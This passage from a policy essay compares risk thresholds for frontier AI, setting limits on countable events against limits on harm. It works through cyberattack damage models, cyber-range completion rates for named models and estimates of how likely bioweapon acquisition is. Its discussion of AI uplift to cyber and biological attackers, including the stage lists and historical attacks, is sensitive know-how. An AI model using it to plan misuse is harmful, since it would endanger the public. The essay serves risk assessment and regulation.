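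This mistake would be easy to make because the usual estimate of the index has a standard error (the typical size of error due to chance) of roughly α / √n, where n is the number of recorded losses. With 100 losses, the standard error is 0.115, which is larger than the gap between the index values in the two columns, so data from 100 well-documented attacks wouldn't be enough to reliably tell them apart.

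Averaging the recorded losses is even worse. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) compares how many observations are needed to estimate an average to a given accuracy. A bell curve requires 30, while the distribution behind the "80/20" rule, whose index is about 1.16, requires around 100 billion. With an index of 1.15, about nine in ten attacks cost less than the average, so the average of a small sample will usually be too low.

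Estimating a frequency takes far less data than estimating the size of the harm. If an analyst has records of 1,000 separate attacks and 7.1% of them cost more than $2.6 million, the standard error of that share is 0.8 percentage points, however large the biggest losses are.

Terrorism is a real example. Mellers and colleagues used data from 1970 to 2007 to estimate an American's annual risk of death from terrorist attacks at 1 in 3.5 million. Most of the deaths behind that figure happened on 11 September 2001. The same calculation made a year before that day would have given a much lower risk, even though the day added only four hijackings to the number of attacks.

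Losses are easier to estimate when they have a ceiling. With a ceiling of $2.6 billion, and any larger loss counted as $2.6 billion, the average loss would be $1.6 million with an index of 1.15 and $2.2 million with 1.05. The second average is 40% higher than the first, whereas without a ceiling it is nearly three times as high. A ceiling like this might be realistic for ransomware that hits one firm at a time, since a firm can't lose much more than it is worth. It is less realistic for a pathogen, because the only sure ceiling is the world's population.

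### The same advantage for harm-defined events

The heavy-tails argument supports setting a limit on an event defined by its harm, such as an attack that costs more than $2.6 million, as much as on an early event such as a break-in. It is therefore no reason to set the limit further from the harm.

When events are defined by the harm they cause, the advantage shrinks as the cut-off rises. Laws in California and New York cover, among other things, AI risks that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). In the ransomware example, 50 attacks a year would produce one that costs over $1 billion about every 265 years if the index is 1.15, but every 116 years if it is 1.05. Above a cut-off of roughly $6 billion, the frequency is more sensitive to the index than the average loss is. The statistics are simple only for events common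 enough to appear in the data, which excludes the worst disasters.

### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

Taleb agrees that yes-or-no forecasts are robust, but he thinks people draw the wrong lesson from this. People care about how much they lose, and someone can predict an event correctly and still be ruined by its size. In 2007, Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a collapse in the American property market. It had arranged its position to gain from a mild fall and lose from a severe one, so it lost $10 billion when the market collapsed.

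An event threshold could mislead a regulator in a similar way. With an index of 1.15, the 7.1% of attacks that cost more than $2.6 million cause 71% of all the damage. About 3.5 of these attacks happen each year, and together they cost $71 million, because their average cost is nearly eight times the cut-off. A regulator who multiplied the number of attacks by the $2.6 million cut-off would estimate only $9 million.

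The number of events can fall while the damage they do rises. Taleb shows this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Suppose 50 attacks a year cost an average of $2 million each. If that average stays the same but the losses become much more unequal, with the standard deviation of their logarithms rising from 1 to 3, the number of attacks that cost more than $2 million falls from about 15 a year to about 3. The damage from those attacks rises from $69 million to $93 million, but a regulator who limited only their number would think things had improved.

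In his book, he compares an ordinary plane crash, which kills perhaps 100 to 400 people, with an imaginary one that kills everyone who has ever flown. He says it makes sense to count ordinary crashes and try to have fewer of them, but for the other kind, people should measure the impact and try to limit it. So an event threshold is safer when the events it covers are of similar size.

Psychologists who study forecasting have disputed part of this. Philip Tetlock is known for tournaments in which people forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions about world events, and for finding "superforecasters" who do unusually well. Taleb and his co-authors had described this research as an attempt to assess extreme risks through sports-like tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) rejected that description in *False Dichotomy Alert* and argued that people can both improve probability estimates and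 warn others about systemic risk.

*The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply from Taleb's side, asks whether the difference between 15% and 17% matters in any practical situation. It can matter under a risk threshold. If a regulator allows a 16% chance of some event, a forecaster who can tell 15% from 17% can tell whether a company has broken the rule. But Taleb could answer that the difference matters here only because of how the regulator wrote the rule, and that the victims still care about the size of the loss.

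One can accept that events are easier to estimate and still prefer to limit harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that thresholds for misuse should be based on expected harm. Its method still relies on evidence about earlier steps, since it uses benchmark scores to set the numbers in a risk model and then calculates how much harm AI adds to the baseline. The result is less certain than the likelihood of an event would be, but it estimates the harm people want to prevent.

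### Events give feedback

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance of happening this year will know by the end of the year whether it happened, provided someone can observe it. She can then calculate her Brier score, the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. She scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Over many forecasts, she can also check her calibration, meaning whether events she gave a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

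People can also score forecasts of amounts by how far each one is from the actual figure, but they learn from this much more slowly when losses are heavy-tailed. For example, an analyst who thinks the tail index is 1.15 when it is really 1.05 expects a typical attack to cost $475,000, when it actually costs $503,000. She may go years without any sign that the average cost is nearly three times what she thinks.

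Developers can also test for steps towards an event before it happens. In a study by Malcolm Murray that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, then estimated how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. The risk model uses these estimates to convert a benchmark score into a probability.

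Splitting a forecast into stages also makes it harder for a company to get the answer it wants. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company could ask a different assessor about each stage, so that no single assessor would decide the overall risk. For a biological weapon, the stages could be ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

Tests like these are more useful for estimating the likelihood of early events than of events defined by harm. A laboratory can measure whether a model helps someone complete a step of an attack, but not how many people the attack would kill. Even for early events, the tests are incomplete. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is an input to a risk model and doesn't cover how attackers behave or whom they target. Experts still have to judge those factors, and their judgements are hard to check.

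### Rare events, adaptive attackers and vague questions

Counting doesn't help with events that have never happened. If ten years pass without a certain kind of attack, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing from the record alone that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without an attack.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) makes a more basic objection, arguing that nobody can think of all the relevant events with frontier AI. In most regulated fields, by contrast, people know which adverse events can happen, can observe them, and have established models of how frequent and severe they are.

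A regulator can set event thresholds only for events that someone has thought of. A limit on total deaths would in principle cover unforeseen events too, though an analyst couldn't forecast deaths from a cause she hasn't imagined. This suggests that events are easier to estimate partly because each covers only part of the danger. For example, estimating the number of ransomware attacks is a much narrower task than estimating all the damage AI will do.

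Unlike floods, attackers also learn from earlier attempts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker whose first 100 attempts fail uses what they learned in the 101st. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. If the attacker improves and each of the next 100 attempts has a 3% chance, the chance of at least one success in those 100 rises to 95%. An analyst who assumes a constant success rate will underestimate the danger.

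Adaptation makes records of past events less useful for estimating likelihood, but it affects estimates of harm at least as much. Criminals who learn may succeed more often and also choose richer victims, in which case past data on both the frequency and the severity of attacks would be out of date.

Vague definitions are a different problem, because they can prevent a forecast from ever resolving. Taleb criticises forecasts of an imminent economic "collapse" or climate "disaster". Such events vary in size, and the forecasts don't specify how large one must be to count. "A major AI-enabled cyberattack" has the same defect. Forecasters could argue for years about whether an attack was major, and the attackers may be the only people who know whether AI enabled it.

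A regulator can make forecasts much easier to check by asking a more precise question, such as whether criminals will lock the files of at least ten hospitals in one country within a month. But thresholds often concern marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, and this can't be observed however precise the question is. Suppose a company forecasts that its model will add 40 attacks to a baseline of 50 over a year, and 90 attacks occur. Nobody can rerun the year without the model, so it remains possible that there would have been 80 attacks anyway and the model added only 10.

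Experiments partly solve this problem. Researchers can give half of a group of volunteers an AI model and the other half only ordinary internet searches, then compare how many in each half complete a step of an attack. The difference directly measures how much the model helps with that step. However, volunteers in a laboratory may be more or less capable than real criminals, and no one is trying to stop them.

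### When the claim holds

The likelihood of an event is much easier to estimate than harm when people notice most of the events and can agree on what counts as one, and when the losses vary widely. The events must also either happen often enough to leave a record or involve steps that developers can test. Ransomware attacks that lock a firm's files meet these conditions fairly well because the firm notices at once, but quiet break-ins don't because the firm may never discover them.

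The advantage also depends on which of the two estimates is worse. In the first example, the analyst knew the number of attacks within a factor of 3 and the damage within a factor of 13, so she gained a lot by limiting attacks instead of damage. Suppose instead that experts know the yearly probability of a rare attack only within a factor of 100, but know how many people it would kill within a factor of 3. If these errors are independent, they know the expected number of deaths within a factor of about 114. The probability of the attack is still slightly easier to estimate, but a regulator would gain almost no accuracy by limiting it instead of the expected deaths.

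## Cyberattacks: estimating attacks and estimating damage

Cybercrime is a good test of whether attacks are easier to estimate than the damage they do. Attacks are frequent enough to leave records, most of the harm is financial, and developers can test a model's hacking skills in a laboratory. Two groups of researchers have recently tried to estimate how much damage AI adds.

### Adding up different kinds of attack

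Both groups use the same basic sum, which extends the earlier ransomware example:

added damage = total over all attack types of [(attempts × chance of success × damage per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)]

AI may let criminals launch more attacks, succeed more often or target richer victims, and the first product covers all of these. Subtracting the second product, the baseline, gives the marginal risk.

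Different types of attack are easier to combine by dollar damage than by number of events. Suppose AI adds 40 ransomware attacks that cost $2 million each and 4,000 invoice frauds that cost $20,000 each. Each type adds $80 million in damage, for a total of $160 million. Together they add 4,040 events, but 99% of these are frauds, so doubling the ransomware attacks would raise the event total by only 1%. A regulator who wants to limit events therefore needs a separate limit for each type of attack or a way to weight them. The obvious weight is average damage, but using it requires the damage estimate that an event threshold was supposed to avoid.

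### Nine scenarios and nine experts

The more detailed attempt comes from the research organisation SaferAI. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues sets out six steps:

1. Choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into the four factors of the earlier ransomware sum: attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which criminals get no useful help from AI.
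4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if criminals had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by making many random draws from the experts' ranges.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, victim and attack. The scenarios range from amateurs redirecting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's hackers stealing weapons designs. The team left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine can't show whether AI makes cybercrime worse in general.

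Two benchmarks served as indicators. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real flaws in published software. For each of five tasks from a benchmark, the experts imagined that criminals had an AI model able to solve that task and every easier one.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every factor and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters and gave a second set of estimates. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms alone had ten factors and so required 50 estimates from each expert.

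That was too much work to repeat for every scenario. For the other eight, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The benchmarks suit some factors better than others. Finding flaws in software is fairly close to what criminals do when they break into a firm. But the team also had to link ransom size to puzzle-solving, and they acknowledge that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. Some experts in the workshop pointed out that criminals already set their demands by what a firm can afford. This fits the earlier point that tests of a model are more informative about events than about harm.

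Another scenario shows the extra work that estimating harm takes. Some criminals steal passwords and sell them. The team modelled in some depth how often the sellers succeed, but had to make rough assumptions about how often buyers use the passwords in a successful ransomware attack and what such an attack costs. An event threshold on stolen passwords wouldn't need those last two estimates.

### The ransomware baseline

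For ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, the estimate without AI is:

10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The $0.8 million consists of about $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom, averaged over victims who pay and victims who don't.

The figure of ten groups is an estimate, not a count. The team started by assuming there were 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 were groups of about ten people, and that 80 of those groups targeted firms of the right size. They then narrowed this further to fit the scenario and arrived at 10, with a range from 1 to 40.

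Attempts are also hard to count, because criminals rarely publicise their failures and firms can report only the attacks they detect. An analyst who knows that 128 attacks succeeded can't tell whether criminals made 2,000 attempts and succeeded 6.4% of the time, or made 200 and succeeded 64%. If the threshold limits successful attacks, she can use the 128 directly as the baseline. But the uncertainty matters for a forecast, because she has to work out how AI would change both the number of attempts and the success rate.

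The damage figures are also uncertain because sources disagree. The average ransom was about $550,000 according to one security company and $2.73 million according to another. Two sources found that about 30% of victims pay, while a survey by a third company found that 56% paid and got their data back.

To check their figures, the team calculated how much ransom income the ten groups would earn. They scaled this up to the roughly 3,000 people in the business and got $600 million a year, not far below the $813 million that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. The check is loose because it assumes that all these criminals earn about the same. It tests an estimate of events against a record of harm, because researchers can trace ransom payments more easily than they can count attempts.

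### What the experts disagreed about

Murray and colleagues found that the nine experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for probabilities of success. We would expect this if damage is harder to estimate than the chance of success. Disagreement about attackers, attempts and damage also grew as the benchmark task got harder, while disagreement about the probabilities stayed about the same.

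However, the event estimate includes the numbers of attackers and attempts, so experts disagreed about it too. The team reported the result for quantities as a group and didn't compare damage with the number of attackers. The finding therefore shows that experts agree more easily on probabilities than on quantities, but not that attacks are easier to estimate than damage.

Even the narrower result may be partly an artefact, as the team point out, because a probability can't exceed 1. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time, AI can't double its chance of success, but the number of criminals could rise tenfold.

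For a more direct comparison, the table shows the high end of each published range (the 95th percentile) divided by the low end (the 5th), so a larger number means more uncertainty. The first column uses the team's baseline ranges, and the other two use the simulated experts' answers.

| | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 40 | 16 | 12 |
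| Recovery cost per attack | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Ransom per attack | 8 | 6 | 6 |

In all three columns, the number of groups is more uncertain than the damage. The chance of success is also fairly uncertain. An attack has several steps, and for three of them, the high end of the estimated chance of success with the best AI of late 2025 was five to nine times the low end. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so these errors multiply.

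A rough calculation shows what this means for a threshold. Without AI, the damage per attack ranges from about $350,000 to $1.9 million, a ratio of 5.4. If the number of groups were the only other uncertain factor, the number of attacks would have a ratio of 40 and the total damage a ratio of about 58 (combining independent errors as before):

√((log 40)² + (log 5.4)²) ≈ 1.76, and 10^1.76 ≈ 58

A regulator who limited attacks instead of damage would have only a slightly better estimate. Uncertainty about attempts and success would make the difference even smaller. The team's analysis across the nine scenarios supports this, since all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty about total damage and an event threshold removes only one of them.

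The damage ranges may be too narrow, because they describe the average damage per attack, which is hard to estimate when losses are heavy-tailed. The average is hardest to estimate for attacks such as sabotage of a power grid, where losses can exceed the value of any one firm. The team say it would probably be better to model extreme losses separately.

It is also unclear how far to trust the experts. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's should normally give a wider range, but the correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the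 humans' estimate of the added damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

### Results for the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest proportional increase was in the scenario where amateurs trick firms into sending money to the wrong account. The factor that contributed most varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. A threshold on attempts alone would therefore miss most of the effect.

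Expected damage fell for ransomware against large firms and for espionage, partly because the simulated experts thought current AI would hinder skilled attackers. It also fell because their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cut off the high values that had pulled up the baseline average.

The team advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and their figures are also out of date. The highest Cybench score they used for late 2025 was 55%. By July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* put the top score at about 93%, close to that of the team's hypothetical AI that solves every task, and rejected the benchmark as too easy.

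### Half a trillion dollars, give or take

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* starts from the total damage of cybercrime, which Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimate at about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They looked at 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and figures for worldwide spending on cybersecurity. Their total includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and the cost of defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations.

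Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, across 859,532 complaints, far less than the figure of $500 billion a year. The FBI total is a lower bound because it covers only what people reported to one American agency. A rule that allowed AI to add 1% to the damage of cybercrime would permit $5 billion in added damage a year based on the $500 billion figure, but $166 million based on the FBI total.

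The paper divides the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimates how much damage criminals would add if they had public access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The table groups the ten types by the skill of the attacker:

| Attackers | Damage without AI | Damage added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill criminals who attack in bulk | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
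| Fraudsters and gangs that attack smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Organised groups that attack large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Experts who attack well-defended organisations | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| State-level attackers | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Almost all the inputs are the paper's own illustrative values. The paper sets the number of attempts, the success rates and the damage per attack so that the rows add up to $500 billion, and it also assumes how much AI adds. For ransomware against smaller firms, it starts with 500,000 attempts a year, of which 20% succeed at a cost of $550,000 each, or $55 billion in total. It then assumes that AI adds 50,000 attempts with a 30% success rate, which adds $8.25 billion in damage.

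SaferAI's baseline for a similar crime was 128 successful attacks a year, compared with 100,000 here. SaferAI's scenario is narrower because it counted only groups of a certain size that break in and extort money in a certain way. The number of successful attacks differs by a factor of nearly 800, while the damage per success differs by a factor of only about 1.5. Comparing a company's estimate with a limit on attacks therefore requires knowing exactly which attacks the estimate covers.

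Counting events can also expose a weak damage model. The paper's baseline implies six attacks a year on critical infrastructure costing $3 billion each, and more than one national-scale attack a year costing $10 billion. Attacks that large would be hard to overlook, yet the public record seems to contain far fewer. The baseline therefore probably either assigns too much of the $500 billion total to the rarest attacks or overestimates the total.

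The paper bases its main conclusion on a comparison with $1 billion a year, a figure taken from a legal benchmark. As a check, it lowers the total damage from cybercrime to $100 billion and estimates that public access to the model would still add $13.6 billion. But this check changes only the starting total and keeps the assumption that AI adds 10–20% to the number of attempts in the first three rows. If AI added only 1% and the total were $100 billion, the added damage would be about $1 billion.

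The estimate also doesn't account for AI that helps defenders. If such AI prevented three-quarters of the added damage in the first two rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

It would be difficult to find out afterwards who was right. An extra $67.9 billion is a rise of about 14%, which no one could detect in a total that may be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Analysts might see a rise of that size in the number of ransomware attacks that firms report, if firms keep reporting the same share of them. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make a risk model easier to correct. This works when the predicted change is large. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage that doesn't happen, reviewers know that something is wrong.

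### A trigger based on a simulated attack

The same paper proposes a threshold that doesn't use any of these dollar figures. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network, called a cyber range, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Under the proposal, a company would have to add safeguards once its model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. This is the lowest in a planned series of thresholds. Higher ones would cover more independent and more difficult attacks.

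The table lists the results collected in the paper. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each true completion rate, calculated with the exact method used in the paper for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks | Plausible completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
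| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

These ranges are very wide. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, GPT-5.5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 40 to more than half. The paper puts the earlier models' success rate below 5%, but ten failures in a row are compatible with a rate of up to 31%. Mythos Preview looks better than GPT-5.5, but if the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. An earlier AISI report recorded 3 completions in 10 attempts for Mythos Preview instead of 6, a difference that chance could also explain.

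The paper justifies the trigger by a change in what models can do. No model from before 2026 had completed the whole attack, but two later models did. This would be true whether the worldwide damage turned out to be $100 billion or $1 trillion. The damage model gives a reason to care about the change, but the trigger doesn't depend on the damage model.

The simulated attack is poorly matched to the damage calculation because it tests for a skill that accounts for only $18 billion of the $67.9 billion in added annual damage. Most of the added damage comes from fraud and other crimes that need little skill, so the calculation still gives $49.9 billion a year for a model that never completes the attack. If the limit were $1 billion, that model would be far above it.

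The paper's "distinguishable from zero" test doesn't prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, as it was meant to. The test requires the lower end of the plausible range for the model's success rate to be above zero. A single success is enough to meet that requirement, however many times the model fails, because a model that has succeeded once can't have a success rate of zero.

The result then depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50. The paper prefers a yes-or-no trigger because a particular rate, such as 5%, would be harder to defend, but whoever sets the number of runs is in effect choosing a rate. Requiring the lower end of the range to exceed 5% would be clearer. That takes at least three successes in 10 runs, so Mythos Preview would meet the requirement on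 either count but GPT-5.5 would not.

The computing budget matters for the same reason. The trigger allows a model 100 million tokens (pieces of text it reads or writes) per attempt. When testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% with no sign of levelling off. A model that always fails within the limit might succeed with a larger budget.

### From a simulated attack to a real one

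Completing the simulated attack provides indirect evidence about only one of the four factors, the chance that an attempt succeeds. It is not itself a potentially harmful event, because no real firm is involved.

Testers on the range give every model the same way into the network, but a real attacker has to find one. SaferAI's baseline estimate of the chance of doing so is 60%. If the rest of the attack also succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 36% of the time. Real firms may also have staff and software that stop intruders partway. A model that works by trial and error could set off alarms, according to one point raised in SaferAI's workshop.

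This gap appears in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which takes a 60% success rate for attacks on large companies from the range but gets 8.4% when it multiplies SaferAI's probabilities for the separate steps. It treats the sevenfold difference as an open question and uses the higher rate, which gives $18 billion of added damage from these attacks. The lower rate would give about $2.5 billion. The two rates may not measure the same thing, since SaferAI's probabilities describe criminals without AI who attack smaller firms.

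The range could also understate the danger. It tests a model against one network, while criminals can try hundreds of firms and rob the ones with the weakest defences. A success rate of 2% would be enough for a gang that can keep trying after failed attacks.

A completed run also doesn't show how many criminals would use the model. Some of SaferAI's experts thought the hardest part of joining the ransomware business wasn't technical. One large operation asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to pay a gang whose name they know. Others thought newcomers could manage without contacts in the business, especially in countries where the police are weak.

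The damage a model adds also depends on who can use it. SaferAI assumed that criminals could use everything a model can do, on the grounds that people still find ways around the safeguards of even the most advanced models. In the other paper's calculation, giving only vetted customers access cuts the added damage from $67.9 billion a year to about $320 million, though this again depends on its authors' guesses about how many criminals would get through. Two companies' models could therefore have the same completion rate on the range but add very different numbers of real attacks.

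## Bioweapon acquisition: a rare event with an uncertain outcome

Very few groups outside governments have ever tried to obtain a biological weapon, while ransomware attacks are so common that analysts can argue over how to count them. The possible outcomes of obtaining a biological weapon also vary far more than those of a ransomware attack, since a group might never use its weapon or might start an epidemic with it.

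### Material, know-how or a working weapon

Koessler and colleagues use "acquisition" in two senses. When they give the acquisition of a biological weapon as an example of a potentially harmful event, they seem to mean a finished weapon. But in their list of five stages of a biological attack, acquisition is only the second, and much of the work comes after it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also puts acquisition second, in a list of six stages, and uses the word to mean obtaining the starting material.

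The estimated rate of acquisition can vary widely depending on whether it means obtaining starting material or a finished weapon. Suppose a group makes an attempt every two years, 40% of these groups obtain material, and 10% of those turn it into a working weapon. On average, a group then obtains material every five years but a weapon only every 50 years. If a regulator allowed one acquisition every 20 years, the rate for finished weapons would be well below the limit, but the rate for starting material would be four times the limit.

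A third possible meaning is know-how, which a chatbot can provide most directly. But know-how is an ability, not an event, and many thousands of trained biologists have much of it, almost none of whom would use it to hurt anyone. Most countries ban possession of a biological weapon outright, but these bans don't make it easier to estimate how often someone will obtain one.

### The historical record

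In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with bacteria, as a trial run for a plan to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill, and nobody died.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It released bacteria in Tokyo without killing anyone, as far as investigators know, and the anthrax strain it used turned out to be harmless. The cult is better known for killing 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it did so with nerve gas, a chemical weapon.

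In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If that is right, he already had lawful access to the material, so it is hard to say when he acquired a bioweapon.

This list leaves out failed plots and individual poisonings, and it may also leave out groups that obtained material but never used it. Tokyo officials investigated a foul smell from one of Aum's buildings in 1993, but they learned only years later that the cult had been releasing anthrax bacteria. Without the arrests that followed the subway attack, that case might be missing too.

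### What 50 years without an attack can rule out

No group outside a government is known to have killed more than 50 people in a biological attack in the past 50 years. That doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the probability of such an attack is p each year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is (1 − p)^50. This falls to 5% when p is about 6%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 50 = 6%

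Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. The statistical rule of three states that if an event hasn't happened in n years, its annual probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. This bound is loose, since 50 years without an attack would still allow an annual probability of about 6%, which means a 46% chance of at least one attack in a decade. The bound also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which people worried about AI dispute.

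When a few cases have occurred, the record also gives a lower limit. The table shows the 95% confidence limits calculated in the same way for three definitions.

| What counts as the event | Known cases in about 50 years | Lower limit per year | Upper limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone obtains biological material for an attack | 3 | 1.6% | 16% |
| Someone obtains a weapon that can kill | 1 | 0.1% | 9% |
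| An attack kills more than 50 people | 0 | none | 6% |

The first row counts all three cases above, although Aum's strain was harmless, and the second counts only the anthrax letters. The upper limit is about ten times the lower limit in the first row and about 90 times in the second. In the third row, the true rate could be once in a hundred years or once in a million. So the record supports the claim that acquisition is easier to estimate than deaths, especially if acquisition means obtaining material. But obtaining material is also the event most likely to go unnoticed, so its true rate could be above the 16% upper limit.

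The record of deaths is even less informative. Five deaths in 50 years is an average of 0.1 a year. If an attack next year killed 100,000 people, the average would jump to nearly 2,000.

### Separate assessors for separate stages

With so few cases, estimates depend on judgement, which makes it easier for a company to get the low estimate it wants. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a separate assessor about each stage. This would limit the problem, because someone who sees only one stage can't easily tell which answer would allow the release. A reviewer can also compare each answer with laboratory evidence on that stage.

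However, the company multiplies the answers together, so small biases compound. If each of five assessors gives half the true probability, the final estimate is 32 times too low. One assessor who answers 0.1% instead of 10% can make the estimate 100 times too low.

A bigger problem is that the stages may not be independent. Suppose one group in ten is skilled and has an 80% chance of passing each of five stages, while the other nine have only a 10% chance at each. For an average group, the chance of passing any one stage is 17%. Five assessors who each consider an average group will all answer 17%, and the company will calculate:

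0.17^5 ≈ 0.014%

The true chance that a randomly chosen group passes all five stages is:

0.1 × 0.8^5 + 0.9 × 0.1^5 ≈ 3.3%

The estimate is more than 200 times too low because most groups that pass the first stage are more skilled than average. Nearly all those that reach the last stage are skilled.

The company can fix this by asking each assessor about groups that have already passed the earlier stages. The right answers are then 17%, 43%, 71%, 79% and 80%, which multiply to 3.3%. But assessors then have to consider which groups get that far and how. To do that, they need to know more about the whole attack, and the proposal was meant to keep that knowledge from them.

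*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses conditional questions of this kind, asked separately for attackers with different levels of skill. It leaves open whether experts' answers would capture the connections between stages. Murray and colleagues also warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different attack. If one assessor pictures a group that steals its material and another pictures a group that makes it, their combined answer may not describe any realistic attack.

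Attackers may also have several ways to complete a stage. If a group can try three independent routes to obtain its material, each with a 10% chance of success, its overall chance of obtaining it is 27%. An assessor who considers only the most obvious route will estimate 10%.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

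About half the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This small difference could be chance, but the trial could also have missed a real benefit. It was designed for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the low rates observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

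There were some signs that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

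The trial measured how much AI helps with some of the laboratory work between obtaining material and having a weapon. The researchers supplied the materials and the laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain them. Participants also did the tasks separately, not as one project. The trial didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die. AI models have also improved since mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to the worst case, as Hong and colleagues warn.

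The result is also too imprecise for a threshold on acquisition. For the three core tasks together, the pooled analysis gives a multiplier of 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If a novice's chance of obtaining a weapon is 1 in 1,000 a year without AI, and AI changes it in the same proportion, then AI adds about 0.03 percentage points, but the true effect could range from a reduction of 0.03 points to an increase of 0.14. A company that had decided to accept an increase of 0.01 points couldn't tell from this trial whether its model was within the limit.

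### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

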